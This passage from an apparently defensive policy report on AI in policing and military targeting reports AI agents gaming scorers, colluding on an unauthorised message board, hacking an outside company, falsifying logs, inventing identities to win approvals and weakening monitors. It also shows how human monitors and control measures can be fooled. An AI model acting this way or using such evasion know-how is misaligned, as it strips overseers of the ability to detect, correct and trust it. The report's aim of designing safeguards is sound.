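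The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year. RTVI, again citing The Washington Post, reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September. An assessor should check whether the Pentagon has published one since. If it has not, they should use the 2023 text.

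### From starting an attack to monitoring it

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its *Joint Targeting* doctrine without announcing it. Only the 2018 version is public, but Bloomberg's reporters read the new one. The new version contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

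When asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current systems and the doctrine's new chapter is about future ones, so both accounts can be true, but the official's statement offers no assurance about future systems.

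Moving an officer from starting attacks to monitoring them reverses what happens when the officer does nothing. If an officer has to start each attack, an intruder must persuade the officer that a false target is real. If the officer only monitors, the attack goes ahead unless the officer stops it, so an intruder can succeed by delaying the picture, flooding the screen with other alarms or cutting the connection. A monitored weapon should therefore stop when it loses contact with the officer. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people step in when nothing prompts them, as a monitoring officer must.

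KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small compared with the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

It also matters which part of the targeting decision the person makes. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone towards the station and its AI then picked the specific target, apparently propane tanks.

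Official standards elsewhere are no more precise about what the person needs to know. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", NATO's calls for appropriate judgment and care, and 42 states have advocated "meaningful human control". An officer who approves a strike based on a forged video might appear to satisfy any of these standards.

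In September 2026, a draft by UN negotiators would have required a person to verify targets selected by AI before a strike, but the United States and Russia had the provision removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays reporting from The Washington Post. The final report still affirms that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with international law (Human Rights Watch, 2026), but it is only advisory.

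A US Senate committee has tried to define human judgment in legislation. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists requirements including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, manual control if something fails, and records of the data and logic behind each target. The records would be especially useful after a suspected takeover, because investigators could trace where a false target came from. But the listed requirements don't include evidence from outside the system. The proposal is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

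### When there is no time to check

A crew with a missile a minute away has no time to confirm the target by telephone. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting some defensive weapons from the senior review. The exemption covers supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as their targets are objects such as missiles and drones.

A rule that lets people overrule a machine on instinct can be as dangerous as one that makes them obey it, because people also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

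Speed also has value beyond emergencies. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, an AI targeting system, to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A slow army may fail to hit a missile launcher before it fires, and its own soldiers or civilians may die as a result.

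Some of the time that software saves could go into checking targets. If it cuts the search for a target from five hours to five minutes, an army that adds a ten-minute check still saves more than four and a half hours. Analysts can also establish long before the attack what a building is for and why a man is on the list, leaving only his current location to confirm in the last few minutes.

The counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. That is fair if the second risk includes the possibility that someone else controls what the system shows. When a launcher is about to fire, a commander may reasonably accept less evidence and record why. The same exception should not cover a man asleep in his house, who will probably still be there in half an hour. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, has told troops to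 be very careful about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Testing the reviewers

An assessor can begin with the log. If operators typically approve an alert four seconds after it appears, they aren't consulting anything outside the system. If they haven't refused one in a year, either the system is nearly perfect or they would approve any alert, and the assessor can only find out which with a test. The assessor should also pick ten recent approvals and ask what outside evidence each operator used.

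For the test, the force agrees to mix 60 false alerts into a month of real ones. Twenty show an ordinary wrong match, 20 use forged video of a volunteer who is at home, and 20 show a volunteer whose watchlist entry gives a false reason. Operators know that tests will happen but not when, and a supervisor stops each test before a patrol leaves.

If the operators approve five of the 60 alerts, their error rate is about 8%, though with so few trials the true rate could be from 3% to 18%. The results for each kind of alert matter more than the total. Operators who reject all 20 wrong matches but approve five of the 20 forged videos are good at comparing faces but have no reliable way to notice a takeover.

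A military exercise can also test the human monitor. The tester freezes the monitor's video while the rest of the system keeps running, and times how long the monitor takes to notice. In a separate trial, the tester cuts the monitor's connection. If the simulated attack continues, the system is treating a lack of response as approval.

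## Planning for an AI system that takes control itself

The AI software that helps an operator check alerts or an officer monitor a weapon could itself be the intruder. Operators and officers usually picture an intruder as a person.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish deliberate misuse of AI from misalignment, where the AI's own aims are at fault. A gang that uses a chatbot to break into the city's cameras is misusing it, and the force can treat the gang as an ordinary intruder with better tools. Misalignment is harder to plan for because there may be no enemy. It matters most with AI agents, which are programs that use software tools and carry out long tasks on their own.

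For an agent to take over a recognition or targeting system, four things have to be true:

- the agent has access to the system or can get it
- it can break through the protections, or do damage with permissions it already holds
- it has an aim that control of the system would serve
- nobody stops it in time

If each of these four conditions has an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of a takeover is about 6% (0.5⁴). The 6% is only an illustration, but even one unlikely condition can lower the total a lot. A police force can do little about an agent's aims, which come largely from its training, but it can decide what the agent can reach and who watches it.

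There is no confirmed public case of a misaligned AI system taking over a camera network or a weapon, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of system.

### Access that the owner grants

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe two ways people could lose control of an AI agent. In one, the agent escapes from its developer, copies itself elsewhere and gathers money and computing power. In the other, which they call institutional compromise, an organisation gives the agent access to important systems, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access. They consider institutional compromise the more urgent problem because it requires only abilities that AI already has.

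Their example is a defence ministry that buys an agent to run military supplies. The ministry connects it to the stock records, transport and budgets, and rushes it into service with little testing. The agent pursues efficiency and begins rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of threats. When officers ask about a decision, it gives explanations that satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding alone. After six months, the supply system depends so heavily on the agent that overruling it would disrupt operations. When fighting starts, forward positions run short of supplies.

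The agent in this story would not set off an intrusion alarm, because it uses only the access it was given. Investigators would have no date for a break-in and no stolen password to cancel. The ministry's own staff would also have helped the agent take control. In several strands of the study, people checked an agent's work less carefully once it had proved useful, and gradually handed over decisions they had never meant to give away.

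The same could happen in the invented city. The force gives an agent a login so that it can recommend which alerts to dismiss. Operators agree with nearly all its recommendations for three months, so the force lets it dismiss the weakest alerts itself. List officers are behind, so the agent starts drafting watchlist entries, and later a supervisor lets it adjust the match threshold at busy times. Each step saves work, but by the end of the year the agent can submit names for approval and can stop every alert by changing the threshold.

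Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody has validated their scenarios against real incidents, because none had been confirmed when they wrote in June 2026. The nearest precedent they give is a small one from December 2025, when a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. That looks more like bad judgement than a bid for control, but the agent did the damage without needing stolen access.

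An owner can avoid most of this danger by not connecting the agent, but few seem likely to do that, since armies and police forces buy such software to save time. A more realistic rule is that permissions expire. Every three months, the owner should compare what the agent can do now with what it was first approved to do, and a named person should justify or remove each addition.

### Breaking into a network

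An AI agent without permission to use a system would have to break in, and AI systems became much better at this during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access. By May the model had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Of these tests, that one most resembles an attack on a system that moves physical equipment.

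In December AISI published results from a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which its designers had hardened and left without a deliberate way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. An older OpenAI model failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

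The conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security team was there to respond, and one of Windows' built-in protections was disabled. A setup error also let the models reach internal services that should have taken work to reach, though they still had no login. However, Zero Energy had no careless users or forgotten old machines, which make many real networks easier to enter.

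Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but he said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He expects similar ability during 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

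An assessor should now assume that a capable agent could get into an unmonitored camera network running old software. These tests don't show whether one could get into an isolated military network with a good security team. Haigh advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and installing fixes within hours.

### What aim a takeover could serve

A sceptic can fairly ask why a language model would have any use for 2,000 street cameras. The best evidence on why agents break into systems comes from an incident in July 2026, in which the reason was trivial.

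OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were mistakenly impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents contacted one another on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

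Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that they broke in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they attacked because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

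A hacking test full of impossible tasks may invite this behaviour more than work in a police control room would. But *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI found similar behaviour across models in different tests. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five sometimes broke the rules of their tasks. More capable models did not cheat more, which AISI took as a sign that training matters more than ability. These were also hacking tests, so the rate in office work could be much lower.

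Impossible tasks are not confined to laboratories either. Suppose the city scores its agent on how often its decision about an alert turns out to be right. At the pessimistic error rate, only 4.5 of the day's 502 alerts are true:

score for dismissing every alert = 497.5 / 502 ≈ 99%

An agent that did this would get an excellent score while every wanted person went free. If the city then told it to miss no wanted person and also never send a patrol to the wrong person, no honest method could meet both demands. The agent might appear to meet them by changing the threshold or the records from which the city calculates the score. Similarly, if an army scored a targeting agent on how many of its proposals officers approve, the agent could raise its score by leaving out the reasons for doubt.

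All this is evidence that agents do forbidden things to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that an agent would seize a weapon as part of a long-term plan for power. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the July agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Bollinger and colleagues warn that words such as "goal" and "evade" can suggest more human intention than the evidence supports. Agents also differ from one another. Commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quote a case in which one agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part.

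A takeover that happens as a by-product of an ordinary task is the better-supported danger. How a takeover comes about matters to researchers trying to fix the training, but it matters less to a man who is stopped by patrols because an agent has altered his record.

### Whether anyone would stop it in time

The July agents set up their main message board on the 8th and began the attack on the 11th. OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the agents stopped early on the 12th, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. A police force should not assume it would notice even one such agent, since one of the world's leading AI companies missed 700 of its own.

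People have caught agents faster when watching for trouble. In another AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that researchers halted it after about an hour. AISI acknowledged that the agents had acted against real people and organisations. During the cheating study, a model facing an unsolvable task tried to reach AISI's own systems and set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

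An agent that changed one watchlist entry a second could alter 3,600 of the city's 10,000 entries in the hour before anyone stopped it. If the server accepted at most 50 changes an hour from all automated accounts together, the agent could alter at most 50. Staff change about 100 entries a day, so they would rarely notice the limit.

Developers are adding their own monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company now monitors agents' complete runs, including their written reasoning, and checks a model's alignment before allowing internal use. These are sensible responses to what happened in July. But AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Monitoring by the developer also doesn't cover a copy of an open-weight model on the city's own servers.

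Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In the cheating study, some models wrote almost no reasoning about the step that broke the rules, while others considered whether a step was cheating and took it anyway.

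### When the intruder reads the logs and writes the code

Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like July's. One reason is that organisations increasingly use AI to run those controls. The table sorts the safeguards from earlier sections, and the limit on changes, by how well they would protect against an agent working inside the system.

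| Safeguard | Against an AI insider | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Holds | Only people can widen them |
| Log copied to a separate machine | Holds | The agent can't write to that machine |
| Physical stop switch | Holds | Staff can work without the agent |
| Limit on changes per hour | Holds | The server counts all copies together |
| Outside evidence, such as a court record | Mostly holds | A person fetches it without the agent's help |
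| Alarm for unusual logins | Weakens | An agent with a login may work at any hour |
| AI review of the log | Weakens | The reviewer may be the same model |
| Code review before an update | Weakens | The agent may have written the code and its tests |
| Two approvers | Weakens | Both may be, or may rely on, the same model |

A safeguard "holds" if it works about as well against an AI system as it does against a person. A flaw in the software that enforces permissions would help either one take control.

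The July investigation shows what can go wrong when an AI system does the analysis. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long records to read and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. In a footnote quoted on the LessWrong page, they say that one AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first might have exaggerated. The investigators found no sign that either had done this on purpose. Commenters pointed out that the model doing most of the analysis had played a small part in the attack.

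AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that using one advanced agent to monitor another is typical. Anyone who has to reconstruct a takeover is in an uncomfortable position, because the log is so large that there may be no alternative to having an AI read most of it. The city can at least use a monitor from a different developer and have a person read a random sample of the log. It can also add records of known misconduct to the log and count how many the monitor reports.

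The records also need protection. In more than 7% of the records in the July investigation, an agent had made it look as if one command had run when another had. Greenblatt describes these as small tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs within their reach, but the investigators saw no successful change to the original records. Keeping the originals out of the agents' reach worked, at least for the week they examined. Their remit did not cover other misconduct, which began in May and continued after 13 July.

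An AI agent that programs the system can weaken the checks on its own work. If it writes both a new watchlist function and the tests for that function, passing the tests is weak evidence that the function works as intended. People should write the tests for anything that touches permissions, logs or approvals. Mathematical proofs are more reliable, provided that people have written the specification. Because Mythos invented identities, whoever approves an update should also confirm, by phone or in person, that the person requesting it exists.

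A rule that requires several approvers is less reliable when the approvers are copies of one AI model. Two copies that read the same file may make the same mistake, so a second AI approver can add as little protection as a second officer using the same compromised computer. At least one approver should be a person who has not seen the agent's recommendation.

Copies also help an attacker find a way in. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding one, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one would succeed. In July, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours. A defence that would delay a single attacker for a month may not last a day against a group like that, so the force should judge its defences by the weakest point anyone could find.

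The city can test its own agent on a copy of the system with no outside connections. The tester gives the agent a job it can't finish honestly, such as checking every alert against the court's records while those records are offline, and leaves one permission wider than the job requires. The agent passes if it reports that it couldn't finish, and fails if it dismisses the alerts unchecked or uses the extra permission to improve its score. The tester should judge the result from the separate log instead of asking the agent, because the models in AISI's study named their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. An agent that recognises the test may behave better than it would at work, so passing doesn't justify giving it wider permissions.

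### Does this distract from present harm?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that policy on military AI has focused on hypothetical dangers while armies were already using AI to find and kill people. They were criticizing the focus on AI helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and did not discuss misaligned systems. But their criticism easily applies to planning for an AI system that seizes a targeting network, which is also hypothetical, while the deaths in Gaza and the wrongful arrests in Michigan and New Jersey have already happened.

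They also give an example of this distraction. A US executive order then in force required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Almost no existing model had used that many, so the rule exempted the models that armies were using. A police force could make the same mistake by commissioning a study of rogue AI while its operators still approve wrong matches in four seconds.

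Many of the controls that guard against people misusing these systems also guard against an AI system that takes control itself. A log of changes to the watchlist can reveal those made by an agent as well as those made by an officer. Requiring a warrant number protects the journalist whether a person, an agent or a clerical error put her on the list. The training records that Khlaaf and colleagues ask for would help investigators after any kind of tampering. Separating military AI from commercial models, as they propose, would also keep models like those in the July attack out of targeting systems, although a military model could be misaligned too.

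Some measures serve only one purpose. Removing personal data from training sets, which Khlaaf and colleagues also recommend, would protect people from surveillance but would not stop an agent from cheating. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning would not have helped Nijeer Parks. When money is short, a force with no AI agent in its pipeline should spend first on preventing wrong matches and unjustified list entries. A force whose agent can already change the list or send patrols has to pay for protection against both these errors and the agent's misbehavior, or take those permissions away, which costs less.

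## Deciding who controls the system: government, supplier and overseers

An administrator can take away an AI agent's permissions in a few minutes. Nobody inside a police force has that power over its chief officer or the company that writes its software, so limits on both have to come from outside.

### Who may decide and who can act

Authority is the legal right to decide what a system does. Practical control is the ability to make the system act or stop, with or without that right. An intruder has control without authority, but lawful bodies can also have one without the other. For example, a legislature might forbid the police to track protesters but have no way to detect it if they do.

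| Who | May decide | Can in fact do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to confirm or refuse an alert | Watch the feeds, delay a response, use a login for private ends |
| Commander or chief officer | Whom to look for, and when to act | Give orders and replace an operator who refuses, but not see inside the model |
| Supplier | What to sell, and on what terms | Shape each version before delivery and withhold the next one |
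| Host | Little beyond what its contract grants | Copy data, watch use and cut off the service, unless the design prevents it |
| Legislature | The law and the budget | Stop money and demand records, but not halt tonight's operation |
| Court | Whether an act was lawful | Order people to stop, or to keep records, once somebody sues |

The host is the company or agency whose computers run the software. If the invented city rents face matching as an online service, the host may be able to see every search and can end the service by closing the account. If the force runs the same software on its own servers, the supplier may not be able to do either.

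For each power over the system (deciding, changing, refusing, watching and switching off), an assessor can ask who could use it immediately without anyone's help. The answers need testing. For example, a technician can disconnect a copy of the system from the supplier for a week. If matching stops because a licence has expired, the supplier can switch the system off, even if nobody intended to give it that power.

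### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The best public evidence on how much control a supplier has comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's AI model for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI attacks without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

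Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

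He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential.

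Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that ban. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment behind it, emailed Amodei new contract language and said "we are very close here".

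### No way into a deployed model

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin decided the California case on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also struck down the designation under the first statute, Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the statute as aimed at secret acts, not at a contract term that a supplier defends openly. According to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

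The technical facts will be more useful to an assessor than the constitutional ones. Michael's assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and can't read what users type. The installed model doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anybody uses it.

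Anthropic's two limits therefore existed only in the contract. The company had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon's systems and could not directly see whether anyone was breaking them.

Most of this evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business and has an obvious interest in the case. But the Pentagon had strong reason to contradict him if it could, and instead it relied on his description of its testing in its own argument. The evidence covers only this arrangement, so a police force that uses a model through the supplier's website can't assume the same protection.

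### Fear of the next version

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The statute in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

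Katsas decided that a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning harm. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about bad motive under the narrower statute. But the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

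The majority worried about what Anthropic could do before delivery. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would also train its contractual limits into the model, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". By then, according to an Anthropic filing reported in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government had stopped claiming that the company could interfere after deployment and instead feared hidden limits that testing might miss.

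The two courts' technical conclusions are compatible because Anthropic could not access the model the Pentagon was running but could shape the one the Pentagon would install next.

The evidence that it would do so secretly is thin. The refusals Lin examined affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin found that the dispute consisted of a question from one unnamed executive, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

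The fear still has a sound technical basis, because nobody can yet test a large model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the hearing in May. But this is true of every supplier's model, so buying from a competitor wouldn't solve the problem. The Pentagon's best answer is that Anthropic had named the uses it objected to, which gave it a motive to block them that a more compliant supplier would lack.

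Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor that insists on a lawful restriction can either give in or risk the label of a national security threat. (Readers who look up the case in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* will find her position stated the wrong way round.)

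Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

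For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the rest of the government may use it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Should a supplier set limits?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority opinion, which leaves the balancing of risks to "the President and the Secretary of War". The limits a company sets can change when its owners or finances change. A supplier that can block a wrongful attack can also block a justified one, perhaps because an enemy has bribed or threatened an employee.

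Commanders also need to know in advance what their software will do. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A crew with a missile a minute away would not have time to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

One argument for giving the supplier a say is that a contract allowing all lawful uses protects people only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote much of that law before software could search millions of records for one person. The government is also usually the first to judge whether its own conduct is lawful. Someone it watches improperly may never find out, and so can't ask a court to check.

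The two uses that Anthropic refused, autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, raise different problems. The limit on autonomous warfare is mostly a claim about reliability, like the maximum load marked on a crane. The Pentagon can test that claim, and the limit should end if a later model proves reliable enough. The dispute over mass surveillance is harder to resolve. Anthropic did argue that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but its main objection is to the power that such surveillance gives a government, and a more accurate model would not remove that objection. The argument that nobody elected the supplier is much stronger against the surveillance limit than against the warfare limit. Congress could settle the matter by deciding which kinds of surveillance to forbid.

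A single supplier's refusal does little to restrain a government. After Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI took over the Pentagon work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would restrict autonomous killing and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints rather than contract terms, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed this in a leaked memo as "safety theater". By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reports. The refusal did put the disagreement on the public record.

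National Law Review warns that, after the appeals ruling, the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay or send out updates. That would be an alarming reason to blacklist a business, but an assessor should still look for these powers in a targeting system. An army needs to be able to deal with them through ordinary contracts and tests, without accusing the supplier of being a threat.

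A buyer can handle most of this before signing. The contract should list what the model won't do, and the buyer should test each new version on every task it expects to need, with a fallback ready for any the model refuses. A limit that the buyer knew about and accepted is not a takeover, but if the supplier secretly trained the same limit into an update, it would have taken over part of the system, even if it had good reasons.

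### When the operator is the danger

All the checks on cameras, lists and logins protect the authorised controller's hold on the system, but in Iran that controller is the main danger to many of the people the cameras record.

Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in March 2025 that the Iranian authorities had installed face recognition at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran to find women not wearing a headscarf. The police also used drones to watch public places. The police and approved members of the public could use an official app, Nazer, to report the number plate of a car in which a woman's hair was uncovered. The owner then received a text warning that the police might impound the car.

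No one had to break into the system, and a more secure network would have served the police better. An "all lawful uses" clause would not have protected the women, because Iranian law requires the headscarf. Independent courts and real elections make a large difference in the United States, and Lin's ruling against the President's order is an example. But the comparison shows that a technical audit can't replace a judgment about the government that owns the system. An assessor has to consider what the worst likely government of the next ten years could do with it, because the cameras will outlast the current government.

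That question also affects what to build. Any later minister or intruder could use a search tool that can find any face in a city. Israel reportedly watched Tehran through cameras that Iran had installed partly to control its own people. A force leaves less to misuse if it deletes non-matching faces within seconds and has never built a way to search for everyone who attended a march. A future government could still start storing those faces and build the search tool, but it would need time, money and the help of people who might object.

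### Power in fewer hands

Such people have often been a check on rulers. Suppose a minister wants to use the invented city's system to follow opposition politicians, and each person who has to help has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper. If the plan needs 200 people:

chance that nobody refuses or talks = 0.98^200 ≈ 2%

If software does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance that nobody refuses rises to about 82% (0.98^10). Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others and fear can silence all 200 at once. But needing fewer helpers still leaves fewer people who could object.

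Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. Once AI can do those jobs, a leader may no longer need to persuade anyone. The paper describes how a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, and every army and ministry that installed the model would be exposed to it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone else could.

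The argument supports both sides in the Anthropic dispute. If the Pentagon's AI has no limits, a president who orders something illegal faces fewer obstacles. But a company executive who secretly controlled military models would be just as dangerous, and the Pentagon is right to want protection against that.

They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Armies should buy from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to seize power with it.

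Some armies have refused to fire on crowds, and replacing them with machines that always obey would remove that safeguard. In other armies, the change might not remove much of a safeguard, since human soldiers have helped with plenty of coups and massacres. Rivals might also have AI. A parliament or another company with equally good systems could detect a plot or resist it, so the danger depends heavily on a few people having much better systems than everyone else.

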